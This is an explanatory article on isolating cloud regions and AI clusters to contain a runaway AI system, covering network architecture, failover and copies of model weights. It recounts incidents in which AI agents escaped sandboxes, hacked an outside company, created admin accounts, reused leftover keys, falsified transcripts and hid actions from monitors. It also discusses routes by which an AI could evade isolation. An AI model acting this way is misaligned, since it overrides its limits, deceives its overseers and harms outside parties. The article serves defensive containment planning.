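# Network isolation of cloud regions and AI data centers

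## Cloud regions, AI clusters and what it means to isolate them

Network isolation of a cloud region or an AI data center means deliberately cutting the network connections around it. Operators might do this in an emergency if an AI system running inside escaped their control and could use its connections to copy itself elsewhere, attack other computers or get help from outside. The machines keep their power and the software keeps running, but it can no longer reach anything beyond the boundary the operators chose.

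No provider has publicly reported isolating a large cloud region for this reason. Anyone planning for it has to rely on related evidence: providers' descriptions of their own designs, reports on outages that accidentally cut regions off, wartime damage to data centers, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got past network restrictions. Understanding this evidence requires a rough picture of how a cloud is organized. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a good main example because it has published a fairly full account of the boundaries between its parts.

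### From server to backbone

The smallest unit that matters is the server, a computer that sits in a rack with others like it. In an AI data center each server carries several accelerators, chips that specialize in the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Amazon also designs its own chip, Trainium2. Amazon gives the sizes in its account of Project Rainier, the system on which the AI company Anthropic builds and runs its Claude models. One server holds 16 Trainium2 chips. Four servers, joined by short and very fast cables, make an "UltraServer" of 64 chips, and a second network with a longer reach joins the UltraServers into a cluster of nearly half a million chips. (Amazon speaks of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but half a million chips at 64 apiece comes to about 7,800. The larger figure fits the number of single servers.)

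A cluster is a set of servers whose connections are fast enough for all of them to work on one computation. Most of the cloud works differently. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's infrastructure manager Alistair Speirs says a traditional data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers, while Microsoft's newest AI sites run one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, explains there that each GPU works through its own slice of the training data, then has to share its results with all the others before they update the model together, so one slow connection leaves the other GPUs idle.

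The data center is the building, or group of buildings, that houses the servers and supplies their power and cooling. A cluster often does not correspond to a single data center. Project Rainier spreads across several. Microsoft's Wisconsin site runs as a single cluster, but according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, it depends on separate facilities to store and process its data, with storage systems as long as five football fields. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance optical network, the "AI WAN" (for wide area network), that connects the Wisconsin site with its twin in Atlanta and both with older AI supercomputers. The company intends single training jobs to run across such sites. An engineer told to isolate a cluster would therefore first have to establish how many buildings it occupies and whether they are in more than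 one state.

An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. A region consists of three or more zones joined by dedicated fiber, and AWS runs each region largely independently of the others. According to *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024), the zones in a region are up to about 100 km apart. This is far enough that a single flood or power cut should not disable two of them, but close enough to keep identical copies of data synchronized with a delay of a few milliseconds. AWS currently lists 39 regions and 124 availability zones.

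A cloud region can extend beyond its main data centers. AWS has "Local Zones", smaller sites near large cities that belong to a parent region but have their own internet connection, and "Outposts", racks of AWS equipment in customers' buildings that depend on the region for management. Google places some of its AI capacity far from the rest of the region it belongs to. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists one such zone in Lincoln, Nebraska, which is part of the region in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and shares software updates and sometimes infrastructure with a parent zone there. Cutting off the Iowa region therefore requires cutting off the Nebraska site too.

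The backbone is the provider's private long-distance network, which connects its regions to each other and to the points where the network meets the internet. Amazon's has nearly 20 million km of fiber on land and under the sea. Data can travel between regions on the backbone without touching the public internet, so a region disconnected from the public internet may still be able to reach the others.

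AWS also sorts its regions into groups called AWS partitions. Each has its own identity system, the software that checks who may do what. AWS's *Partitions* describes the result as a hard boundary, so credentials from the commercial regions do not work in the Chinese or US government regions. The term is easy to confuse with "network partition", which engineers use for a state in which parts of a distributed system run but cannot reach each other. Isolating a region or cluster means deliberately creating a network partition. AWS partitions are relevant to this only because they limit where one set of credentials works.

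The other two large providers, Microsoft and Google, use the same terms with some differences. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has over 70 regions. Microsoft's *What are Azure regions?* explains that not all of them have availability zones, and that some are in fixed pairs, which certain services use to back up one region in the other. Google Cloud builds each region from three or more zones but manages all its regions through one global system, and it balances some of the underlying internal services across several regions. Based on the published designs, isolating one region seems to mean cutting it off from more shared systems at Google than at Amazon, although Google says it aims for each region to survive the loss of the others.

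### How a cloud takes orders and finds its way

Most cloud services are split into a control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources or sets the routes that traffic takes, and a data plane, which does the service's ordinary work. Launching a virtual machine (a rented computer that exists as software on a shared server) is a control-plane action. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, attach a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and apply security rules. Keeping the machine running after that is data-plane work. AWS keeps its data planes simpler than its control planes so that they fail less often, and designs them to carry on in their existing state if the control plane breaks, a property it calls static stability.

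An AI model already running on a set of servers is part of the data plane, so a broken control plane would not stop it. But cutting a connection through software requires the control plane, because somebody has to change a route or a firewall rule and the change has to reach every device that enforces it. Operators who have lost the control plane, or who suspect that the AI system has access to it, may have lost their quickest way to isolate anything.

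Three other mechanisms control how a region connects to the outside world, and switching off each one has a different effect.

Peering is the physical and commercial arrangement in which two of the internet's many thousands of separately run networks connect directly and exchange traffic for themselves and their customers. Each AWS availability zone reaches the internet through two "transit centers", where AWS peers with several tier-1 providers, carriers so large that they can reach the whole internet without paying another network to carry their traffic. If an operator unplugs a peering connection, traffic across it stops in both directions.

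A cable is of little use until the routers at each end have information about which addresses can be reached through it. Routers exchange this information using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network's routers announce the blocks of numeric addresses they can reach, neighboring networks pass the announcements on, and routers elsewhere use them to pick a path. When a network withdraws an announcement and no other announcement covers the same addresses, outsiders can no longer send anything to those addresses. Packets may still be able to leave, because the outward path depends on what the neighbors announce. An operator who wants to stop traffic in both directions has to cut off both the inbound and outbound paths.

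The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names that people and programs use, such as the name of a website, into numeric addresses. Deleting a name makes a service hard to find and breaks any software that looks it up. But changing DNS alone does very little for containment, because the cable and the route stay in place and a program that already has the numeric address can still connect.

### Why the regions are separate

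Amazon divided its cloud to stop faults from spreading, not to contain a runaway program. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, traces the idea to March 26, 2008, when the company launched its first three availability zones in Northern Virginia. No two zones could share a power supply, a core network or a building.

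Soon afterwards Amazon planned its second region, in Ireland, and the engineers considered joining the two in a seamless global network. Machines in Virginia and Ireland would have had open connections to each other, and S3, Amazon's file-storage service, would have become "one big S3" that customers could read and change from either region. The engineers dropped the plan because an error could have spread from one region to the other, and a region that failed along with its neighbor couldn't serve as a backup. Amazon instead gave each region its own full copy of the services. When it later added features that copy data between regions, it built them so that neither region has to wait for the other, with safeguards against spreading errors. For the same reason, staff commonly install new software in one zone at a time, and new engineers learn early never to work on two zones at once.

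A software fault in Virginia should therefore not spread to other regions, but a program running there is not confined in the same way. The backbone still joins the regions, and customers can replicate data and link their private networks across them. The hard boundary for credentials lies around the AWS partition, which may contain many regions. This design leaves open nearly every connection that a customer, or a program acting with a customer's permissions, might use.

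This engineering is meant to provide fault isolation, which keeps services running when something fails. Emergency isolation has to stop a running system from communicating. Both draw a boundary around a region, but they have opposite standards for success. If nine of a region's ten outside links break, the redundancy has worked because the tenth still carries traffic, but an attempt to contain an AI system would have failed for the same reason. Much of what makes a cloud reliable also makes it harder to cut off: two transit centers for every zone, duplicate fiber between them, and data planes that keep working when their control planes fail.

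The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is the closest thing to a region designed to be cut off. Amazon opened its first region in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, for European governments and firms that worry about depending on American infrastructure (Amazon, 2026). It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other regions and has its own identity system, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, classes it as a new AWS partition. Only EU residents operate it. In exceptional cases, authorized staff can use a replica of the source code to maintain its services, and Amazon claims that the design allows it to continue "operations indefinitely" if it loses contact with the rest of the world.

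That claim comes from a launch announcement, not a test. If it is true, a provider can build a region with no critical dependence on the outside, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of disconnecting it. But the design Amazon chose to keep the region running after disconnection would also give any AI system inside everything it needed to keep running.

### Five degrees of isolation

"Isolate the data center" can mean several different things, and an operator who gives the order without saying what to cut off from what may get the wrong kind of isolation. The table lists five degrees of isolation, from narrow to wide. A tenant, in the first row, is a customer whose machines share the provider's infrastructure with other customers' machines. Egress is traffic that leaves a machine, a cluster or a region.

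| Degree | What the operators sever | What still connects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block one tenant's egress | Traffic leaving that tenant's machines for anywhere else | The tenant's machines with each other; all other tenants as before |
| 2. Separate a cluster from its data center | The links from the GPU servers to storage, users and schedulers | The GPUs with each other; the rest of the data center as before |
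| 3. Cut a region from the public internet | Peering and any other internet connections of the region | The region with the provider's other regions, over the backbone |
| 4. Cut the region from the backbone too | Internet connections and the provider's own links to other regions | Management links, customers' private lines, and everything inside the region |
| 5. Cut every link, including management | All of the above, with the private lines and the management network | Only the machines inside the region, with each other |

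The first degree needs no special equipment, since clouds routinely apply rules to individual customers' traffic. It works only if the AI system has stayed within the tenant's account. If the system has obtained credentials for other accounts, isolating the tenant's account will not contain it.

In the second case, the operators cut the front-end network but leave the back-end network, which carries data between the GPUs, running. The cluster could go on computing with the data already in its memory and on local disks, but it could not fetch new data from storage elsewhere or answer users. At a site like Microsoft's in Wisconsin, where the whole data center runs as one cluster, this would affect few people who don't use the cluster. Where a cluster spans several sites, the operators have to choose between isolating them as a group, which leaves the long-distance links between them running,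 and isolating each site separately.

The third and fourth degrees of isolation differ greatly. A region that has lost its internet connections but kept its backbone can still reach the internet through another region, unless the operators also filter traffic on the backbone. At Microsoft, the fourth degree would have to cut off the AI WAN as well as the ordinary backbone. The fourth degree would also do far more damage than the third. Customers in the region would lose contact with the outside unless they had their own private lines, and some customers elsewhere might suffer too, because a few services that AWS offers worldwide have their control plane in a single region.

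The out-of-band network, a separate network that staff use to manage equipment when the production network is unavailable, sits between the fourth and the fifth. Keeping it connected lets operators monitor the region and reverse the cut remotely. It is also a path into and out of the region, so an AI system that gained access to it would not be isolated. If the operators sever it, only people in the building can still control the machines.

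The wider degrees of isolation do not include the narrower ones. Even after the fifth degree, an AWS region is still three or more availability zones connected by fast fiber, holding many customers' machines and data. An AI system confined to that region could no longer reach the outside world but might still reach all of those machines and data, so operators who cut off a whole region may also have to block the tenant's outbound traffic or separate the cluster.

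## Deciding whether isolation would contain the AI system

Before operators choose how wide a cut to make, they have to decide whether any cut would work. Isolation contains an AI system if, once the links are down, the system can no longer affect anything beyond the boundary or get help from there. That depends on six conditions:

1. The operators know which hardware the system runs on.
2. No usable copy of it runs anywhere else.
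3. No agent or program that it started is still active outside. (An agent is an AI model connected to software tools, so that it can run commands and work through long tasks by itself.)
4. The harm it could do requires an outside connection.
5. The system has not compromised the operators or the tools they will use to make the cut.
6. The cut comes before the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or any useful credentials have left.

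If one of these is false, isolation may still limit the damage, but it won't contain the system. The best evidence on whether they hold in practice comes from a July 2026 incident that involved a research environment, not a whole region.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without direct access to the internet. But on July 8 some of them reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

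METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The investigators warn that their data missed a small part of the activity, and that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

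OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and allowed testing to resume on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Another alert followed on July 19. On July 20, twelve days after the July 8 escape, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, stopped the tests and imposed a small emergency isolation by blocking all outgoing traffic from workloads in that research environment.

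### Why each condition matters and how to test it

Engineers can only cut off machines they have found. To check that they have found them all, they can compare the scheduler's list of jobs with the power each rack draws and the traffic it sends, and look for servers that are busy without an assigned job. They also need a list of every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and of the machines that have loaded it. Making these checks complete can be hard even within one company. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind most of the attack was shut down. On July 29 they found another checkpoint from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

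Isolation won't contain an AI system if a usable copy exists elsewhere. To use a copy of a large model's weights, someone would need enough suitable hardware to run it. Responders can look for copies in storage records and in the logs of large outgoing transfers. They can also rule out some thefts because the files are too large to have been transferred in the time available. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

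An agent can also leave something running outside without copying itself. A script on a rented server can run without the model, and stolen files stay wherever the agent put them. In the July incident, the agents used four accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another to store data. If OpenAI had isolated its research environment on July 14, the agents would have lost contact with those accounts, but only the services or the account holders could have cleaned them up. To test this condition, responders have to trace each outgoing connection and ask whoever runs the other end what is there now. They should use logs that the system could not edit. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

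A misaligned system could do some kinds of harm without any outside connection, such as deleting data or sabotaging the training of another model. Between July 13 and 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on the company's own network. Isolating the whole data center would not have separated the agents from that cluster. Operators can test a proposed boundary by listing everything the system can reach inside it, along with its permissions there, and asking what it could do with them if nobody outside could interfere. If the answer is unacceptable, they need to draw a narrower boundary or stop the system completely.

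The condition about operators and tools matters because most cuts rely on software that anyone with the right permissions can control. On July 20 OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The agents had also obtained cloud credentials and used them to create new connections that potentially opened some internal systems to internet traffic. An AI system with this kind of access might undo a cut as soon as somebody made it. Responders can reduce the risk by working from freshly installed computers with new credentials, and by checking from outside that traffic has stopped. If they can't trust the control plane at all, somebody has to disconnect the equipment by hand.

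People are harder to test. A staff member may have been deceived, or may have come to sympathize with the system, and this won't appear in any log. Requiring approval from two people who have had no dealings with the system is a crude safeguard, but it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the manipulation.

The last condition depends on when the system could first have got out. In July that was at least eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Everything the agents could read in that period has to count as exposed. One of OpenAI's signing keys, which someone could use to forge administrator credentials, had reached an outside site. Credentials can also outlast the agent that stole them. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

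Lost credentials are easier to remedy than lost weights because their owner can revoke them but cannot revoke a copy of a model. An operator that isolates the system late may still contain it if only credentials have left, provided that someone revokes them before they are used to get into another system. Earlier detection would also help. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate by running the monitor on past activity after tuning it with hindsight.

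### Networks that only seemed closed

OpenAI had another escape two months later. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached another company's chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the agent sent at least 20 queries. It was trying to identify the writer of a blog post but failed, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

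This time, monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said its safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and although the second was right, detection did not lead to a prompt stop.

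In both the July and September incidents, "no internet access" meant that rules restricted traffic on a network that still had working connections. The July tests needed some internal services, and the September run relied on filters to keep its traffic off the live internet. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against trusting filters, but much weaker evidence about cutting cables, because no cables were cut in either one. Blocking one tenant's egress also relies on rules, so the same doubt applies. A responder who hears that a cluster "has no internet access" should ask which connections physically exist and who last tested the restrictions on them.

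OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking and says either one would have prevented the September escape. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the new defenses, and they found new paths to the internet, among other flaws, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. Its infrastructure still has the outside connections it needs to operate. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

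The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave agents live internet access in an evaluation that began on July 25, and told them which systems were off limits. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, and OpenAI says two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model. With no closed network, the only boundary was an instruction, and a responder should give an instruction no weight when deciding whether a system is contained.

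### Four kinds of deployment

The prospects for isolation depend heavily on how an organization runs the model.

The most favorable case is an internal model on one cluster. The developer owns or rents the hardware, has records of the jobs, and can cut the cluster off from everything else without disconnecting paying customers. The most likely weak points are the company's internal tools, which a research model may have broad access to, and forgotten checkpoints in shared storage. If an alert comes within minutes, as it did in September, the conditions may well all hold. They did not all hold by July 19, even though that case also involved an internal model, because the agents had already been using outside accounts and had taken over some of the tools needed to respond.

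Cutting one region off from the internet and the backbone does not stop a commercial model served from many regions, because the operator has placed the same weights on servers around the world and the other regions keep answering requests. The provider's software may also redirect the isolated region's customers to them. If training has given the model a dangerous tendency, every copy has it, and the operator has to withdraw the model everywhere. If the problem is one long-running agent with its own notes and stolen passwords, isolating the servers that hold that agent could work, as long as its notes aren't in a database that other regions share. An operator who cannot yet tell which problem it has should assume the tendency is in the weights.

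Many AI agents consist of a model and a controlling program that keeps the list of tasks, sends text to the model, and carries out the actions the model returns. If the program runs on a customer's machines and the model runs in a cloud region, isolating the region from the internet cuts the agent off from its model, so it can no longer plan. But the program keeps its files and credentials, any commands it has already launched continue, and it could connect to a different company's model if someone has set it up to do so. Isolation also cuts off service to every other customer of the region. It would be far better for the provider to suspend that customer's account and ask the customer to shut down the program. The provider could identify the account from its logs, but these might not show what the customer's machines did with the model's answers, so the provider would need the customer's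 help to check for activity outside the region.

Finally, some models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. If someone runs one on rented servers and it gets out of control, the cloud company can find the machines through its billing records and block the tenant's outbound traffic. That may contain the running instance, including any plans and credentials it has collected, but it cannot contain the model, because other copies existed before the incident. The block is still worth making because a fresh copy would not have the first one's plans unless the first had sent them out. Detection is the larger difficulty. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, point out that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, so the first warning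 may come from a victim.

### If the system has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American nonprofit research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what happens when nearly all of these conditions have failed. He assumed that an AI threatened a catastrophe and had spread around the world, or was about to, and asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice. One option was to shut down the global internet so that the AI could neither copy itself further nor coordinate its copies. He considered three ways to do this.

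The largest carriers could withdraw their BGP announcements. This would require controlling nearly all of them at once, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. A capable AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.

He thought shutting down the top level of the Domain Name System was more feasible, because twelve organizations run its 13 root servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need domain names.

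The remaining option was to physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where many networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain, and he considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to organize finding and removing it without the internet.

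Isolating one region is a much smaller job than shutting down the global internet. A single company controls most of the equipment, should know where the links are, and doesn't need the agreement of foreign carriers. The damage falls mainly on that region's customers, whereas a global shutdown would hit hospitals, banks and power grids everywhere. Vermeer's pessimism about a global shutdown doesn't extend to local measures such as network segmentation, which he leaves out of his analysis and says are probably critical to an overall strategy. But two of the difficulties he describes still apply on a smaller scale, because redundant links make a complete cut hard and the AI keeps running afterwards.

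Isolation also has to come early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a plan, prepared in advance, for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. The exercises suggest that officials would have few good options left if the operators of the first affected data center had waited too long to isolate it, although a two-hour role-play can't establish what is technically possible.

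### Arguments for and against

The argument for isolation is strongest when operators have identified a system but don't yet understand what it has done. They can act before they finish investigating and reconnect if the alarm was false. Isolation also preserves evidence in the servers' working memory, which cutting the power would erase. METR could reconstruct the July attack only because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

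Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. If so, no AI could send a signal where no path exists. Complete isolation should therefore work as well against a very capable system as against a weak one, but a capable system is much more likely to find a path that the engineers overlooked.

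Operators should disconnect the cluster even if a copy of the AI may already exist elsewhere, because the original could make more copies while it stays connected. They should also keep searching for existing copies. In the meantime, they should announce only that they have cut the cluster off from the internet, which they can check, and not that they have contained the AI, which they can't yet confirm.

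Critics might also worry that an isolated system could persuade staff to reconnect it. It might claim that customers are in danger, or offer to help repair the damage. During the July incident, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). So such agents already consider asking humans for help. The best reply is that investigators can study the machines without conversing with the system, and the decision to reconnect can belong to people who have never interacted with it.

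False confidence seems to me the more serious problem. In early July OpenAI's responders found a real compromise, closed the holes they knew about and resumed testing, and the agents escaped again within a day or so. A region-wide cut could create the same false confidence on a larger scale. It would help to treat the cut as provisional until someone has tested it from both sides, but this takes discipline when thousands of customers are waiting for service.

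Isolating a system might also delay stopping it completely. While it runs, it can keep looking for a way out and damaging whatever is isolated with it. If the operators can stop every process at once, and the evidence they need is safely on disk, they should stop it. Isolation is more useful when they can't find all the processes, don't trust the control plane, or can't agree that a stop is justified. Disagreement is likely, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In August OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule may not have covered the September alert. But the staff who spent those two and a half hours unsure whether to stop the run could have disconnected it from every network in the meantime,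 though this would have lost them some training time. Operators can also combine the two measures, as OpenAI did on July 20 when it stopped the tests and blocked the outgoing traffic.

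## Locating copies of model weights and workloads in other regions

Isolating one region would not normally contain a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because usable copies are usually running in other regions for ordinary business reasons. The developer or a cloud provider put most of these copies there on purpose, so they aren't hidden and somebody should have a record of each one, but no single organization has all the records. Several of the systems that make a cloud reliable can also create new copies, or start up old ones, while responders are still looking.

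### Why one model is in many places

Developers place the same weights in many regions, often with competing cloud providers, so that customers get fast answers and don't lose the service when one building fails. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists four services that offered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure and the company's own. Other versions of Claude, for national security work, ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor their use.

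Within a region, the provider loads the weights onto many groups of chips, because each group can answer only a limited number of requests at once. Servers may also keep the files on local disks so they can restart quickly. Deleting the weights from central storage therefore does not affect servers already running them.

Training produces more copies. A training run saves a checkpoint at intervals so it can resume after a hardware failure, and researchers keep many of them to compare or build on. Developers and customers then fine-tune the model, training it a little further for a particular use, and each fine-tuned version is a new set of weights. Some of these versions move between regions. For example, Microsoft offers a cheap type of deployment for testing fine-tuned models that can run in any Azure region and is automatically deleted after 24 hours.

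Product names are a poor guide to which deployments share the same weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in their safeguards. A responder who withdrew only one would leave the same weights running under the other name.

Responders also have to find workloads, the jobs and programs that use the weights. A workload that isn't running can be stored as a container image, a package of the software that a server needs to start a program. The image often doesn't include the weights, but anyone who has both can restart the workload on new machines within minutes. Running workloads can be hard to find too. The Anthropic report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster while the company was not logging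 that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents. None of them were monitored, so a search of the monitoring records would not have found them. Staff only found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which Anthropic believes was a mistake.

### How requests move between regions

Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers, can process a customer's request in a region the customer did not pick. AWS calls this cross-region inference (inference is running a trained model to get an answer). The customer chooses a profile, which is in effect a named list of regions. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes the source region, where the request starts, from the destination regions, where Bedrock may process it. In an example from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that starts in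 Northern Virginia may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. Global profiles extend the list to every commercial region (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025).

Bedrock chooses the destination region automatically. According to AWS, it can use regions that the customer has never enabled, so a customer's list of enabled regions doesn't show where its requests have run. Global profiles cost about 10% less, which gives customers a reason to choose them.

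The other two large providers have similar arrangements. Microsoft's global deployments may process a request in any Azure region where the model is deployed, and they get new models first. Google customers can send requests to a global endpoint, a single network address for the whole world. Google Cloud warns them that they "can't control or know" which region will process a request. Yao and Pareek (2025) explain in *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI* that Google sends each request to a region with spare capacity. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends this endpoint over the narrower ones.

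Even a regional setting may cover more than one region. Google Cloud now promises only that a request to its Iowa endpoint will stay within the United States. Microsoft's "Standard" deployments may also process requests in several regions of the same geography, according to a recent version of its documentation quoted by the Japanese site Timewell.

These systems move requests rather than weights, but a region can only answer if it already has a copy of the model or can load one. The list of destinations is therefore a good place to start searching, though it can go out of date. AWS's global profiles grow as it adds regions, although it never changes a geographic profile's list after creating it.

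Cutting a region off from the public internet would not stop this traffic, because Bedrock's cross-region requests stay on Amazon's network. Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API* explains that requests from machines in Google's cloud to the model service also stay inside Google's network, even when they use the service's public addresses. An agent's controlling program could therefore keep consulting its model in another region after losing internet access. To prevent that, the operators would have to cut the provider's backbone as well or suspend the account's access to the model service.

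AWS records where each request ran but keeps the log in the source region, so responders should copy the log elsewhere before they isolate that region.

### What storage systems copy

Storage systems differ in how much they copy automatically. Within an AWS region, services can keep synchronized copies in several zones, so responders should assume that stored weights exist in more than one building. Data that a customer creates in one AWS region stays in that region unless the customer replicates or copies it to another. AWS's automatic replication between regions works only within a partition, and the commercial, Chinese and US government regions are in separate partitions. If the weights are in both a commercial region and a Chinese or US government region, somebody must have transferred them separately, and responders should look for a record of that transfer rather than a replication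 rule.

Microsoft promises to keep stored data in the customer's chosen geography, which may include several regions. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, which is weaker evidence than the documentation, the company may copy data between regions of one geography, such as East US and West US, to protect it against loss. A customer could therefore have a second copy in another region without asking for one. Google keeps a customer's own model weights in the location the customer selected, whichever endpoint handles the requests.

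Most copies between distant regions are asynchronous, meaning the storage service accepts the original first and sends the copy afterwards. Small files usually arrive within seconds or minutes. For large files, the link speed sets a minimum delay. A 1 TB checkpoint takes over 13 minutes to cross a 10 Gbit/s link, even with no other traffic. A full training checkpoint can be several times larger because it also stores the training state. At ten times the size, it would take over two hours, and if the run saved one every hour, the replica would fall further behind each time.

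This delay can help the responders. If they cut the link while a checkpoint is still in transit, the other region may have only an older version or an incomplete file. They have to inspect the files that arrived to find out which, because the replication settings alone don't show this. Deleting the original doesn't reliably remove the copy, since many backup systems are designed to keep deleted files. If both sides of the cut continue to update a database, their versions can diverge.

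### Why failover can undo the isolation

Failover is an automatic switch to a standby system when something breaks. The software that triggers it cannot distinguish a deliberate disconnection from a disaster. When a region stops responding, a routing service may redirect its users to a second region. The added demand may cause that region's autoscaler, a program that matches the number of machines to the load, to start more machines. Each new machine fetches the container image and the weights from the nearest replica. A job scheduler may also restart an interrupted job from its last checkpoint on a different cluster. The workload that the operators meant to stop could then be running again with internet access, without anyone having decided to restart it.

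How likely this is depends on the provider and on what the customer has set up. Google's global endpoint automatically tries another region when one is full, and Yao and Pareek recommend it to customers who want protection against regional disruptions. Microsoft's global routing seems less complete. The company warns that a failure in a deployment's primary region affects all traffic that goes there first, so some requests might fail. A customer's own agent will normally restart elsewhere only if someone has arranged it, and it will continue its old plans only if its notes were replicated too.

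Responders should change the relevant settings before they make the cut. If they wait, the cut will trigger the failover, and some of the controls they need may be inside the isolated region. The following order deals first with whatever would make a new copy usable:

1. Stop machines in other regions from loading the affected weights and container images, by withdrawing read permission or disabling the encryption key. This blocks new copies whichever program tries to start them, including programs the responders have forgotten. Machines that have already loaded the weights will keep running.
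2. Pause replication and scheduled backups of the weights, the checkpoints and the agent's notes. These may be sending data at that moment, and nobody can recall what has already left.
3. Turn off automatic restarts in the job schedulers and hold any queued work. Microsoft aims to finish its global batch jobs within 24 hours but warns that they may take longer, so a job that someone submitted before the cut could run the next day.
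4. Fix the number of machines that serve the affected workload in other regions, so the autoscaler cannot add more.
5. Turn off automatic rerouting for that workload immediately before the cut. It can wait until then because it normally does nothing while the region is still answering.

If the AI system can read the control plane, the first change could warn it. It would be safer to prepare all five changes in advance and make them at nearly the same time. They should apply only to the affected workload, because other customers will need their own failover once the region is isolated.

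These steps won't stop a standby that is already running. AWS advises customers who want reliable recovery to keep spare machines running, so that they don't depend on the control plane to launch new ones in an emergency. A customer who does this across regions may have a complete second copy of the workload ready to take traffic, which responders have to find and shut down separately.

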